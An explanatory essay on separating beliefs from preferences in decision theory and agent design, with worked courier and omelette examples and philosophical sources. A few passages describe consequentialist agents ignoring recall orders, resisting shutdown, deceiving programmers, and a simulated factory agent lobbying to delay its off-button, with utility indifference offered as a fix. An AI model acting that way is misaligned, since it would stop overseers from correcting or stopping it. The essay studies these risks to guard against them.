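# Separating beliefs about the consequences of actions from preferences over outcomes in agent design

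## What it means for beliefs and preferences to be separate

Decision theorists and designers of artificial agents commonly describe an agent by its beliefs about how the world works and its preferences about how things turn out. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat or a delivery robot. Poole (2006), in *Agents, Decisions, Beliefs, Preferences, Science and Politics*, adds capabilities to the description and argues that this makes it complete, so two agents that match in all three respects should act alike.

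Some designs put an agent's beliefs and preferences in separate parts. One part predicts what each available action would bring about, and the other ranks the results. The agent chooses by combining the predictions with the ranking, and nothing else in it influences the choice, so no belief triggers an action by itself. Animals and machines often depart from this design, usually because a shortcut takes less computation.

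### The rule, and a robot that follows it

An *outcome* is a state or whole history of the world that an action may bring about. The *world model* is the part of the agent that holds its beliefs about consequences and predicts outcomes from situations and actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, includes in the world model a transition rule, T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that the world moves from state z to state z′ when the agent takes action a. The *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. A *policy* is any mapping from situations to actions, whether it comes from a planner or a printed list of instructions.

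An agent that keeps beliefs and preferences separate computes the expected utility of each action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and takes the action with the largest total. P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, comes from the world model. U(o) comes from the utility function. Choosing in this way, by predicting outcomes and evaluating them at the time of choice, is *consequence reasoning*.

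The rule needs numbers because most actions have uncertain outcomes. In the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) point out that a plain goal such as "reach the destination" often doesn't determine what the agent should do. Goals such as speed and safety may conflict, or no action may be certain to achieve any of the goals. Utilities let the agent weigh the chance of success against the value of success.

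Suppose a courier robot must carry a parcel across a river. If it takes the bridge, it has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.2 chance of arriving late. If it wades through the ford, it has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 chance of ruining the parcel. Its utilities are 10 for arriving on time, 4 for arriving late and −20 for ruining the parcel. The table shows the expected utility of each route, first with these numbers and then with one of them changed.

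| | Bridge | Ford | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 | bridge |
| New belief: bridge on time with chance 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | 7 | ford |
| New preference: late is worth −10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 | 7 | ford |

A delivery robot that usually takes a bridge might drive through the river instead for either of two reasons. News of roadworks on the bridge could raise its estimate of the chance of arriving late, which changes only its beliefs. It could also be serving a customer who cannot use a late parcel, which lowers the utility of arriving late and changes only its preferences. An observer who saw only the switch could not tell which had happened, and decision theorists have long disputed how far choices can reveal beliefs and preferences separately.

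A change in belief doesn't always change the choice. If p is the probability of being on time by the bridge, the bridge's score is 4 + 6p, which is higher than the ford's 7 whenever p is above 0.5. The robot could therefore lower its estimate of p from 0.8 to 0.6 and still choose the bridge.

If a stored rule, "take the bridge", replaces all this machinery, it produces the same behaviour in the original situation with almost no computation, but it doesn't respond to either change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a similar observation to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The stored rule doesn't qualify, and neither does a rock that happens to block a stream in just the right place, since the rock would stay put even if blocking the stream began to do harm.

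### Direct links and shortcuts

A *direct link* exists when a belief or perception influences action without going through predicted outcomes and their evaluation. The rule "If it is raining, take the bridge" is a direct link because the rain reading determines the robot's action without changing any P(o | a) or using the utilities. A direct link can also bias a choice that is otherwise based on predicted outcomes. If a programmer adds 2 points to the ford's score whenever the sun is out, the ford wins by 9 to 8.8 on sunny days, even though the sunshine doesn't change any of the robot's predictions.

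If beliefs are not linked directly to actions, a belief such as "the road is wet" affects what the agent does only by changing a predicted outcome that the agent cares about. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, longer braking distances make a collision more likely, and a collision has low utility, so driving slowly scores better than driving fast. If any of these steps were missing, the belief would not affect the agent's speed. Russell and Norvig give a similar example of an automated taxi. When it starts to rain, a taxi that reasons about consequences updates its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour adjusts. If the taxi instead runs on condition–action rules ("if the car in front is braking, brake"), someone has to rewrite many of them.

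Shortcuts come in several forms that fail in different ways, and the simplest is a stimulus-response rule. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the classic psychological account of habit, in which repetition, aided by reward, strengthens an association until the stimulus activates the response automatically. In the courier's case, seeing the river triggers the turn towards the bridge. According to *We Need a Shared Understanding*, a set of lecture slides on behavioural science, a habitual action depends on the strength of the link between stimulus and action, whereas a goal-directed action depends on the belief that it leads to an outcome and the desire for that outcome.

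A cached value is easier to mistake for consequence reasoning, because the agent compares scores. The robot has learned from past reward that the bridge is worth about 8.8 and the ford about 7, and it picks the larger number. The scores don't record which outcomes produced them. In their neuroscience review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes that they predict" and note that the agent can acquire new ones only through direct experience. Suppose late parcels become worth −10, and the robot moves its stored score a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. On average, the bridge's score after n more crossings is 6 + 2.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which does not drop below 7 until the tenth crossing. The robot that reasons about consequences switches to the ford before the next trip. Researchers call choice from cached values or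 a learned policy *model-free*, and choice with a world model *model-based*.

An agent with a stored plan may have reasoned about consequences once, when it picked the plan. Melnikoff and colleagues give the example of a regular tea drinker for whom teabag, hot water and pouring have fused into a single unit, "make tea". A goal starts the unit, and each step then triggers the next. A courier might have had good reasons for choosing the stored plan "leave the depot, turn left, cross the bridge, ring the bell", but would still follow it to the bridge when the bridge was closed. Stored plans and cached values can also coexist in the same person, as in one experiment that Melnikoff and colleagues review, where both contributed to people's choices.

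All of these shortcuts can produce sensible behaviour for years, so we have to intervene to tell them apart from consequence reasoning. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for goal-directed action: the behaviour should reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the outcome should be desirable at the moment of choice. These criteria match the two edits to the courier's numbers. Outcome devaluation, a test from animal learning, tests the second criterion by making the outcome less desirable and checking whether the animal takes the action less often without further training.

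Separation can also fail in the opposite direction, when preferences distort beliefs. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a paper on motivated reasoning, models this by multiplying the probability of each state by an increasing function f of its utility and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the courier's outcomes, the formula is

P̂(o | a) = P(o | a) × f(U(o)) / Σ P(o′ | a) × f(U(o′)).

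Suppose f gives a weight of 5 to on time, 4 to late and 1 to ruined. The robot's estimate of the chance that the ford ruins the parcel falls from 0.1 to about 0.02, while its estimate of the chance of a delay on the bridge falls only from 0.2 to about 0.17. The ford now scores 9.35 and the bridge 9.0. The robot therefore takes the ford, the only route that can ruin the parcel, because f lowers the probability of the worst outcome the most.

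This leak is hard to detect from an agent's conclusions alone. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed identical numerical data under different framings, with subjects that included elections and geopolitics. Their conclusions shifted with the framing, in line with their prior beliefs. For example, they thought manipulation was more likely in a Venezuelan election than in a United States one. But an agent with no preferences about elections would also interpret ambiguous figures in light of its prior beliefs, and would be right to. The shift therefore does not show that preferences influenced the conclusions, and the study also examines the agents' analytical steps for signs of motivated reasoning.

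### Philosophical sources

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that belief alone does not move us to act. Reason can discover what causes what, but this knowledge leaves us unmoved if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. In his account, the impulse to act comes from a passion, such as the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reason only directs it. Hume adds that if someone wills an action purely as a means and then learns that it would not produce the desired effect, they become indifferent to the action. In the courier's arithmetic, too, a route's score depends only on where it leads.

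Humeans hold that a belief leads to action only when a separate desire is also present. An obvious objection is that some beliefs seem to move people at once, as when someone who comes to believe that the building is on fire heads for the door. *Direction of Fit*, an essay on this debate, explains that Humeans accept such connections, however quick and hard to break, and require only that the desire be present too. If they are right, the speed of a response is poor evidence that a belief produced it without a desire.

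"Direction of fit" is a metaphor for the difference between beliefs and desires. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list and a detective who writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he has made a mistake in what he bought, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Michael Smith later tried to turn the metaphor into a test. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that presents p as false, while a desire for p tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring p about.

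Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples to the direction-of-fit test for both belief and desire. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants a team to win, but the desire fades as the team starts to lose. One could repair the test by requiring that the person *believe* what the perception shows, but that would make the account of belief circular. An engineer who builds the courier has less need of such a test, because each number's place in the formula makes it a probability or a utility, but an investigator would need one to tell beliefs from preferences in a trained system with no labelled parts.

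The separation may also have evolved late. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food and calls, the call both indicates that food is here and brings the chicks to it. Millikan thinks it reasonable that a chick does not form a belief about food, consult a desire to eat and infer that it should run over; the call "connects directly with action". Pure beliefs and pure desires require more of an animal, because they are useful only if it can combine them by practical inference. Millikan thinks that human intentions may also both describe and direct. Someone who intends to leave at six is disposed to leave at six and can also plan dinner around that fact. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's claim, combined with the core of the theory of content behind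 it, implies that all representations both describe and direct, so there would be no pure beliefs to separate from preferences.

*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of how pure beliefs might have evolved. It begins with detection systems, which map a single cue to a single response, as when a cockroach runs from a gust of air. These systems need few resources but are easy to exploit. Predators lure fireflies, for example, by copying the flashes of their mates. Where better control is worth the extra resources, selection can favour animals that integrate several cues and can respond in more than one way. Sterelny calls the result *decoupled* representation, an internal state that tracks the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book,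 contrasts this with an ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate and inevitably carries the corpse out. The ant has no separate state for "there is a corpse here" that it could use for another purpose.

Sterelny doubts that preferences became separate states in the way beliefs did. He argues that the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so a signal such as thirst can be reliable enough to drive drinking directly. A built-in ranking can settle conflicts between drives. Spurrett replies that internal signals have limits too, and that an animal with belief-like states would gain from tracking the value of outcomes systematically. If Sterelny is right, an animal could have a general-purpose store of beliefs and still lack anything much like a utility function.

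### Consequentialist cognition and pseudoconsequentialism

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes a related distinction. A system does consequentialist cognition when it selects an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This use of "consequentialist" is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist, but only within the domain of the board.

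Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only preference is for more paperclips. The prediction that it would improve its own intelligence given the chance holds only if four assumptions are true: it can forecast what happens if it does and if it doesn't, it forecasts more paperclips if it does, it ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and it outputs the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

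Other systems, called *pseudoconsequentialist*, behave in some ways as if they selected actions for their results, but they contain no explicit model and make no forecasts. Spiders, roughly speaking, weave webs in order to catch prey, but natural selection produced this behavior without forecasting, by preserving the genes of spiders whose webs had worked. Similarly, a program that has learned the video game Pong may simply be repeating moves that won before, without representing what would happen if the paddle moved elsewhere. As long as the game stays the same, an observer can predict its play well enough by assuming that it chooses moves because they will win.

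The difference shows when the environment changes. When humans began to use birth control, natural selection did not immediately react, and human genes still reflect an ancestral world in which sex led to children. The Pong player would be similarly slow to adapt if someone altered how the ball bounces. Both resemble the courier's stored rule, except that a slow outside process can eventually rewrite them. It therefore matters whether one is describing the learning process, which may adapt over thousands of rounds, or the policy it has produced so far, which does not adapt at all.

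### The case for separation, and its costs

The case for building agents with separate beliefs and preferences rests on several claims, any of which could be false of a particular system. One is that people can correct each part alone. Poole observes that data can test beliefs, since the best theory is the one that predicts best, but no observation or calculation settles a dispute over preferences. He imagines a politics in which candidates campaign on their values and computers work out which policies would serve those values. That requires a world model that anyone can inspect and correct without first agreeing about values. Correcting the model alone also requires that nothing else in the agent depends on the error. If someone had raised a utility to compensate for a pessimistic forecast, fixing only the forecast would make the agent's choices worse.

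A further claim is that one model can serve many goals. When Russell and Norvig's goal-based taxi is given a new destination, it works out a new route using the same knowledge of the streets, whereas a taxi with stored rules for when to turn needs new rules for each destination.

Separating beliefs from preferences should also help engineers locate faults. *Math for AI safety* mentions a pizza drone with a mislabelled map, which makes its world model wrong. Such a drone could have the right preferences and still deliver to the wrong house. To find the fault, an engineer compares the drone's predictions with what happened. If the predictions were accurate but the delivery was still bad, the fault is probably in the utilities or in the search that combines them with the predictions. An engineer can't make this comparison for an agent that follows a stored rule, because it makes no predictions.

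Knowing an agent's beliefs and preferences should also let people predict what it will do in new situations. One experiment in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* involves this kind of prediction. Participants watched an agent walk from work to home by the shortest path, either twice or eight times, and then a new shortcut opened. An agent that plans should take the shortcut however often it has walked the old path. But if the agent has formed a habit, its choice depends on the number of repetitions, so an observer needs to know its history as well as its aims.

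The last claim is that forecasts stay unbiased because preferences do not influence the part that makes them. The reweighting formula shows what goes wrong when they do. Designing the agent with two separate parts does not guarantee this independence. If training rewards the forecasting part for the results of the actions that follow, its forecasts may drift towards whatever leads to the rewarded results.

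Separating beliefs from preferences also has drawbacks, and the most obvious is the computation needed to choose an action. An agent that looks ten steps ahead with three options at each step has 59,049 sequences to consider, even if it ignores chance. Dolan and Dayan note that the demands on processing and working memory quickly become unrealistic as the search deepens, while a model-free agent relies on memory instead of this calculation. However, model-free learning uses experience less efficiently. Storing every answer in advance is not practical either, since Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for a chess player would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

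Another drawback of separation is that when an agent uses one model for many goals, a single error in the model can spoil its pursuit of all of them. An error can also prevent its own correction. A courier that wrongly estimates a 0.3 chance of being on time by the bridge will avoid the bridge, and so will never make the crossings that would correct the estimate. A robot with a cached value of 8.8 for crossing, learned from real trips, keeps crossing and does better.

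The design's most serious drawback comes from what makes it useful. An agent that searches for actions by their consequences can find means that its designers never considered, including harmful ones, while an agent that only follows the rule "take the bridge" cannot. If a recall order would make the parcel late, a courier whose utilities depend only on the parcel will rate ignoring the order highly, even if nobody gave it a wish to disobey. Arbital lists resisting shutdown, building subagents and deceiving programmers among the strategies that arise by default when an agent has some degree of consequentialism and some grasp of the relevant domain.

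One response is to build systems that reason less about consequences, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions or a program that only imitates a human. Yudkowsky doubts that this removes the problem. People would ask the oracle for plans and then carry them out, and a faithful imitation of a human who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning somewhere. A process that does not forecast can also produce systems that do, as natural selection produced humans. Yudkowsky does not consider the attempt hopeless, but he expects some versions to face a trade-off between safety and usefulness that no design can resolve.

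## Savage's omelette and whether choices reveal a split

A courier's switch from the bridge to the ford doesn't show whether its beliefs or its preferences changed, but a longer record of its choices might. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) set out conditions under which a person's choices determine both a set of beliefs and a set of preferences, and introduced the scheme with the example of making an omelette.

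### States, acts and consequences

A cook is finishing an omelette that someone else started by breaking five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl and may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without inspecting it. In Savage's terms, the condition of the egg is the *state* of the world, and the three options are *acts*. What happens to the cook is the *consequence*, which corresponds to an outcome. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

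The table adds illustrative utilities in brackets, and the last column gives each act's expected utility if the cook puts the chance of a good egg at 0.9.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) | 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) | 8.8 |
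| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelette (8) | 6.2 |

The cook breaks the egg into the bowl. With these utilities the saucer becomes the best choice once the chance of a good egg falls below 0.875, and throwing the egg away becomes best below 0.25.

The scheme can be extended to handle most complications. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette can work with four states instead of two. A cook who worries about what to eat after a disaster can consider longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out badly. Taken to the extreme, a person would choose one policy for a whole lifetime, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He thought people have to apply the scheme to small, artificially isolated problems, and he knew of no general rule for selecting them.

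### What Savage proved

Savage's theorem starts from a person's preferences between acts and assumes nothing about beliefs or utilities. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

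Savage proposed inferring beliefs from bets. To find out whether someone thinks a brown egg is more likely to be good than a white one, he would let them choose one of the eggs and pay them a dollar if it turned out to be good. He preferred this to asking because he had little interest in a state of mind that showed only in talk. He would also replace both eggs with guaranteed good ones, whichever egg the person chose. Otherwise, a dollar might matter more to someone left with a bad egg, and the choice would reflect the dollar's value to them as well as their beliefs.

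Choices between enough bets of this kind rank all events by probability. One axiom requires that events can be split as finely as one likes, for example by tossing a coin repeatedly, and this turns the ranking into numbers. Gambles with known probabilities can then measure utility. The scale might run from 0 for the ruined omelette to 10 for the six-egg omelette with no washing-up. The six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is then worth 9 if the cook is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the best consequence and a 0.1 chance of the worst.

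Two of the axioms matter most for the split. One is the *sure-thing principle*, a form of independence. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequence in some state, replacing that shared consequence with another must not change which act the person prefers. This is why an act's score can be a sum with a separate term for each state.

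People often violate the principle. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version of Maurice Allais's example with 100 lottery tickets. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the lottery with the $2,500 prizes. The change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same, so no assignment of utilities to the amounts yields both preferences.

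The other axiom requires a person to rank consequences in the same order whatever the state. Someone going on a picnic might seem to violate it by preferring a bathing suit to a tennis racket, then reversing that preference on hearing that the picnic won't be near water. Savage replied that owning a suit or a racket isn't a consequence in his sense. The consequences are more like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

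This reply has a drawback, because the theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. *Decision Theory* points out that the more detail the consequences include, the more of these assignments make no sense. In the omelette example, the cook must already rank an act that leads to "five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed" even when the sixth egg is rotten. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a forum post comparing Savage's theory with its main rival, objects to making agents rank acts that are clearly impossible.

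### A second cook who makes the same choices

Suppose a second cook thinks the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten. Her utilities are 1.8 times the first cook's when the egg is good and 0.2 times the first cook's when it is rotten.

| Act | First cook, P(good) = 0.9 | Second cook, P(good) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 | 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0 = 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8 | 0.5 × 16.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 8.8 |
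| Throw away | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2 | 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 6.2 |

The two cooks agree about every act, including those not in the table. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) gives the general method, which decision theorists have known for decades. If we replace the probability p of each state with another probability q and multiply every utility in that state by p/q, each product of probability and utility stays the same, so every preference does too.

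This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem, because his probability function is unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. A plain five-egg omelette is worth 8 to the first cook whether the sixth egg was good or rotten, but to the second cook it is worth 14.4 if the egg was good and 1.6 if it was rotten. She still ranks consequences in the same order in both states, which is all that Savage's axiom about states requires. Baccelli argues that no stricter axiom about preferences between acts could rule out utilities like hers. An observer could even attribute the same beliefs to all of Savage's agents and explain every difference in their behavior by their utilities.

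Watching the cooks learn doesn't help tell them apart either. Suppose they float the egg in water and see a result that is four times as likely with a rotten egg as with a good one. The first cook's probability of a good egg falls from 0.9 to about 0.69, and the second cook's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The first cook's scores become 6.9, 8.4 and 6.6, and the second cook's 3.6, 4.4 and 3.4, so both switch to the saucer.

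Choices reveal more about the cooks' preferences than about their beliefs because, as Baccelli notes, the rescaling preserves the order of utilities and of utility differences within each state. When the egg is good, each cook loses a third as much utility by having to wash a saucer after making a six-egg omelette as by going from that outcome to a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted.

Even this fails if the agent thinks that its choice of act affects which state occurs. Baccelli describes an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. An agent whose utility equals the payment values the act at 25. A second agent also values it at 25 if it thinks that choosing the act changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and its utility for this act is the square root of the payment. The second agent could be a manager who can make high profits more likely, but only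 through unpleasant effort. If such cases are allowed, choices don't determine either the beliefs or the desires.

### Jeffrey's theory and the traveller

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, does away with Savage's division into states, acts and consequences. Beliefs and desires both attach to propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways pᵢ in which it could be true:

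Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent doesn't have to rank impossible acts, and a smoker can take account of smoking's effect on how long people live, which is awkward in Savage's theory. But under Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, preferences determine an agent's beliefs less precisely than they do under Savage's. *Decision Theory* notes that two probability functions can fit the same preferences while disagreeing about which of two propositions is more probable.

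Abram Demski's forum post *Probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandit country (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely, hasn't decided which path to take, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25.

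Demski transforms these numbers by rotating a diagram. A simpler method with the same effect is to multiply each combination's probability by 1 − V/2, where V is its desirability, and divide V by the same factor.

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
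| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

Going left used to have a desirability of 0.25, and going right −0.25. These values are now about 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. All other preferences also stay the same, because a proposition that had desirability V now has desirability V/(1 − V/2), which increases with V. But the new beliefs are strange, because the traveller now treats going left as evidence of being in Right World (probability 5/7) and going right as evidence of being in Left World (probability 2/3).

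One commenter on Demski's post objects, roughly, that the traveller knows the choice of path has nothing to do with which world this is. That knowledge would rule out the new numbers, but it is a belief, and an observer who knows only the traveller's preferences doesn't know about it. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this limit and thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine beliefs. For those who want a unique answer, he suggests adding conditions on the person's judgments about which things are more likely. Richard Bradley instead extends the preferences to cover conditional propositions of the form "if p, then q".

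### Wei Dai's question

If the same preferences can be split into beliefs and values in several ways, one can ask why they should be split at all. Wei Dai raised this question in a 2009 post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. Dai's worry was partly practical, because people tend to think that beliefs can be wrong in a way that values can't. For example, under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what an ideal humanity would want by replacing people's mistaken beliefs but treating their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, the choice of what to correct is arbitrary too.

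Dai divided the question in two, first asking why human preferences satisfy independence even approximately. A common answer is that people who violate independence can be made to pay repeatedly for trades that return them to where they started. Dai doubted this because preferences can violate independence without being circular. Several commenters doubted that human preferences satisfy independence.

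The second part is about why minds should represent that structure with a probability function and a utility function. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions would do just as well. In the traveller's case, adding 2 to each of the old desirabilities makes them positive. Multiplying them by the old probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one gives a second function Q, with values 0.375, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.3125 in the order of the table. Ranking propositions by the ratio Q/P reproduces the traveller's preferences, with 1.125 for going left and 0.875 for going right. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms guarantee a ratio of this kind. The two functions can also be blended. The new probabilities in the table equal 2P − Q, and the preferences don't determine whether P or this blend represents the traveller's beliefs.

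A commenter on Dai's post offers two tentative answers. The first is that a fixed utility function makes learning easier, because the agent has to update only its probability function when evidence arrives, whereas an agent with two probability functions has to update both. The second is that the usual split makes it easier to share information. If people start from similar beliefs and differ mostly in their utilities, an expert can tell a trusting listener their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. Both are reasons for evolution or an engineer to build a mind this way, but neither gives an observer a way to check whether a particular mind works like this.

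The commenters soon ran into that difficulty when discussing a dog that is poked with a hot poker after barking and then barks less. They offered three explanations, all of which predict this change in behaviour. One commenter thought the dog now valued barking less. Another thought it had learned that barking leads to pain, and disliked pain as much as ever. The first replied that the learning might only weaken the connections that trigger barking, in which case there would be no fact about whether a belief or a value had changed.

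### Preferences and mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and preferences. But people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about such a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. All the person's biases go into the planner. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so further watching would add nothing.

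For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy from it. Suppose a cook always breaks the sixth egg into the bowl. She may want an omelette and plan sensibly. Her planner may output the same actions whatever her rewards are. She may get a reward of 1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else, and greedily collect it. Or she may hate omelettes and reliably choose the worst act by her own standards.

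Scientists usually choose among competing hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and show that this doesn't help. Any program of this kind must contain enough information to generate the policy. The explanation that ignores rewards contains the policy and almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds hardly any length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a cook who loves omelettes from one who hates them.

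A realistic account of a person should be longer, since it has to record how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is longer, and label this a conjecture. The other results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could contrive a language in which the true account is the shortest.

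People nevertheless work out each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* (about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour) that they can't have learned from observation alone. Many methods for inferring preferences add such assumptions explicitly. Some assume that people choose better options more often but make random errors, and some build in particular biases such as short-sighted planning.

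*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds an assumption about how beliefs affect choices. In its setting, an AI agent tries to learn a person's goals from their choices between short stretches of behaviour. Suppose one stretch earns 3 points and leaves a robot where the person expects it to earn 2 more, while another earns 1 point and leaves it where the person expects 6 more. The person picks the second because they expect a total of 7 points rather than 5. A learner that assumed people count only the points within each stretch would wrongly conclude that the second stretch itself earned more. Marklund and Van Roy's model adds the person's own estimate of future points, and they prove that it can recover the person's goals even when that estimate is wrong. Their proof avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making additional assumptions, in the form of axioms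 about the person's preferences.

### An edited utility that imitates a false belief

Engineers can also deliberately use utilities to stand in for beliefs. Baccelli points out that a state with probability zero affects choices the same way as a state in which every consequence has the same utility. If all the first cook's utilities were 5 when the egg is rotten, she would act as if she were sure it was good and break it into the bowl, unless she was certain it was rotten.

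Stuart Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* applies this to AI agents that people may want to switch off or redirect. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 point throughout. In each time step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the press. If lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent loses 2 points and gains about 6, so it lobbies.

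The designers could try to remove the incentive by adjusting the rewards. In Holtman's simulations, a reward of 2 points for each electric car after the press stops the lobbying, but a reward of 2.5 makes the agent lobby for an earlier press. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the right balance when the button is pressed, so the designers don't have to find it in advance. The agent then receives whatever compensation brings its expected total to what it would have been without the press.

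Until the press, this agent makes the same choices as one convinced that the press will never come, even though its world model may predict the press accurately. An observer who assumed it had ordinary utilities would attribute a false belief to it. It also has some of the weaknesses of an agent that actually holds that belief. For example, it has no reason to spend anything on keeping the electric assembly line in working order, since the compensation will make up for any loss.

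### Lewis on desire as belief

All of this assumes that beliefs and desires are different things, but some opponents of Hume deny that they are fully independent. One version of their view, which the philosopher David Lewis called *desire as belief*, holds that a rational agent desires something exactly to the extent that she believes it would be good. Lewis argued in papers from 1988 and 1996 that decision theory rules this out.

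Let A be the proposition that it will snow tomorrow, and G the proposition that snow would be good. Desire as belief requires the desirability of A to equal P(G), and to equal P(G | A) once the agent learns that A is true. Lewis also assumed *Invariance*, the principle that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. He reasoned that the desirability of snow is an average over the ways it could snow, and that learning that it will snow doesn't change their relative probabilities. Together these assumptions imply that P(G | A) = P(G), so whether it snows is always independent of whether snow would be good.

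Ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose that A and G are independent, each with probability 1/2, and a reliable friend says that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case where both are false, leaving three equally likely cases. P(G) therefore rises to 2/3, while P(G | A) stays at 1/2. The agent has done nothing irrational, but it can no longer satisfy the thesis.

Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply by questioning Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. That theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so it assigns zero desirability to anything the agent is already certain of. Once she knows that it will snow, the desirability of snow drops to zero, however much she was hoping for it. Lewis's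 argument fails without Invariance, but that doesn't establish the thesis, and Stefánsson and Bradley refute some versions of the thesis without using Invariance.

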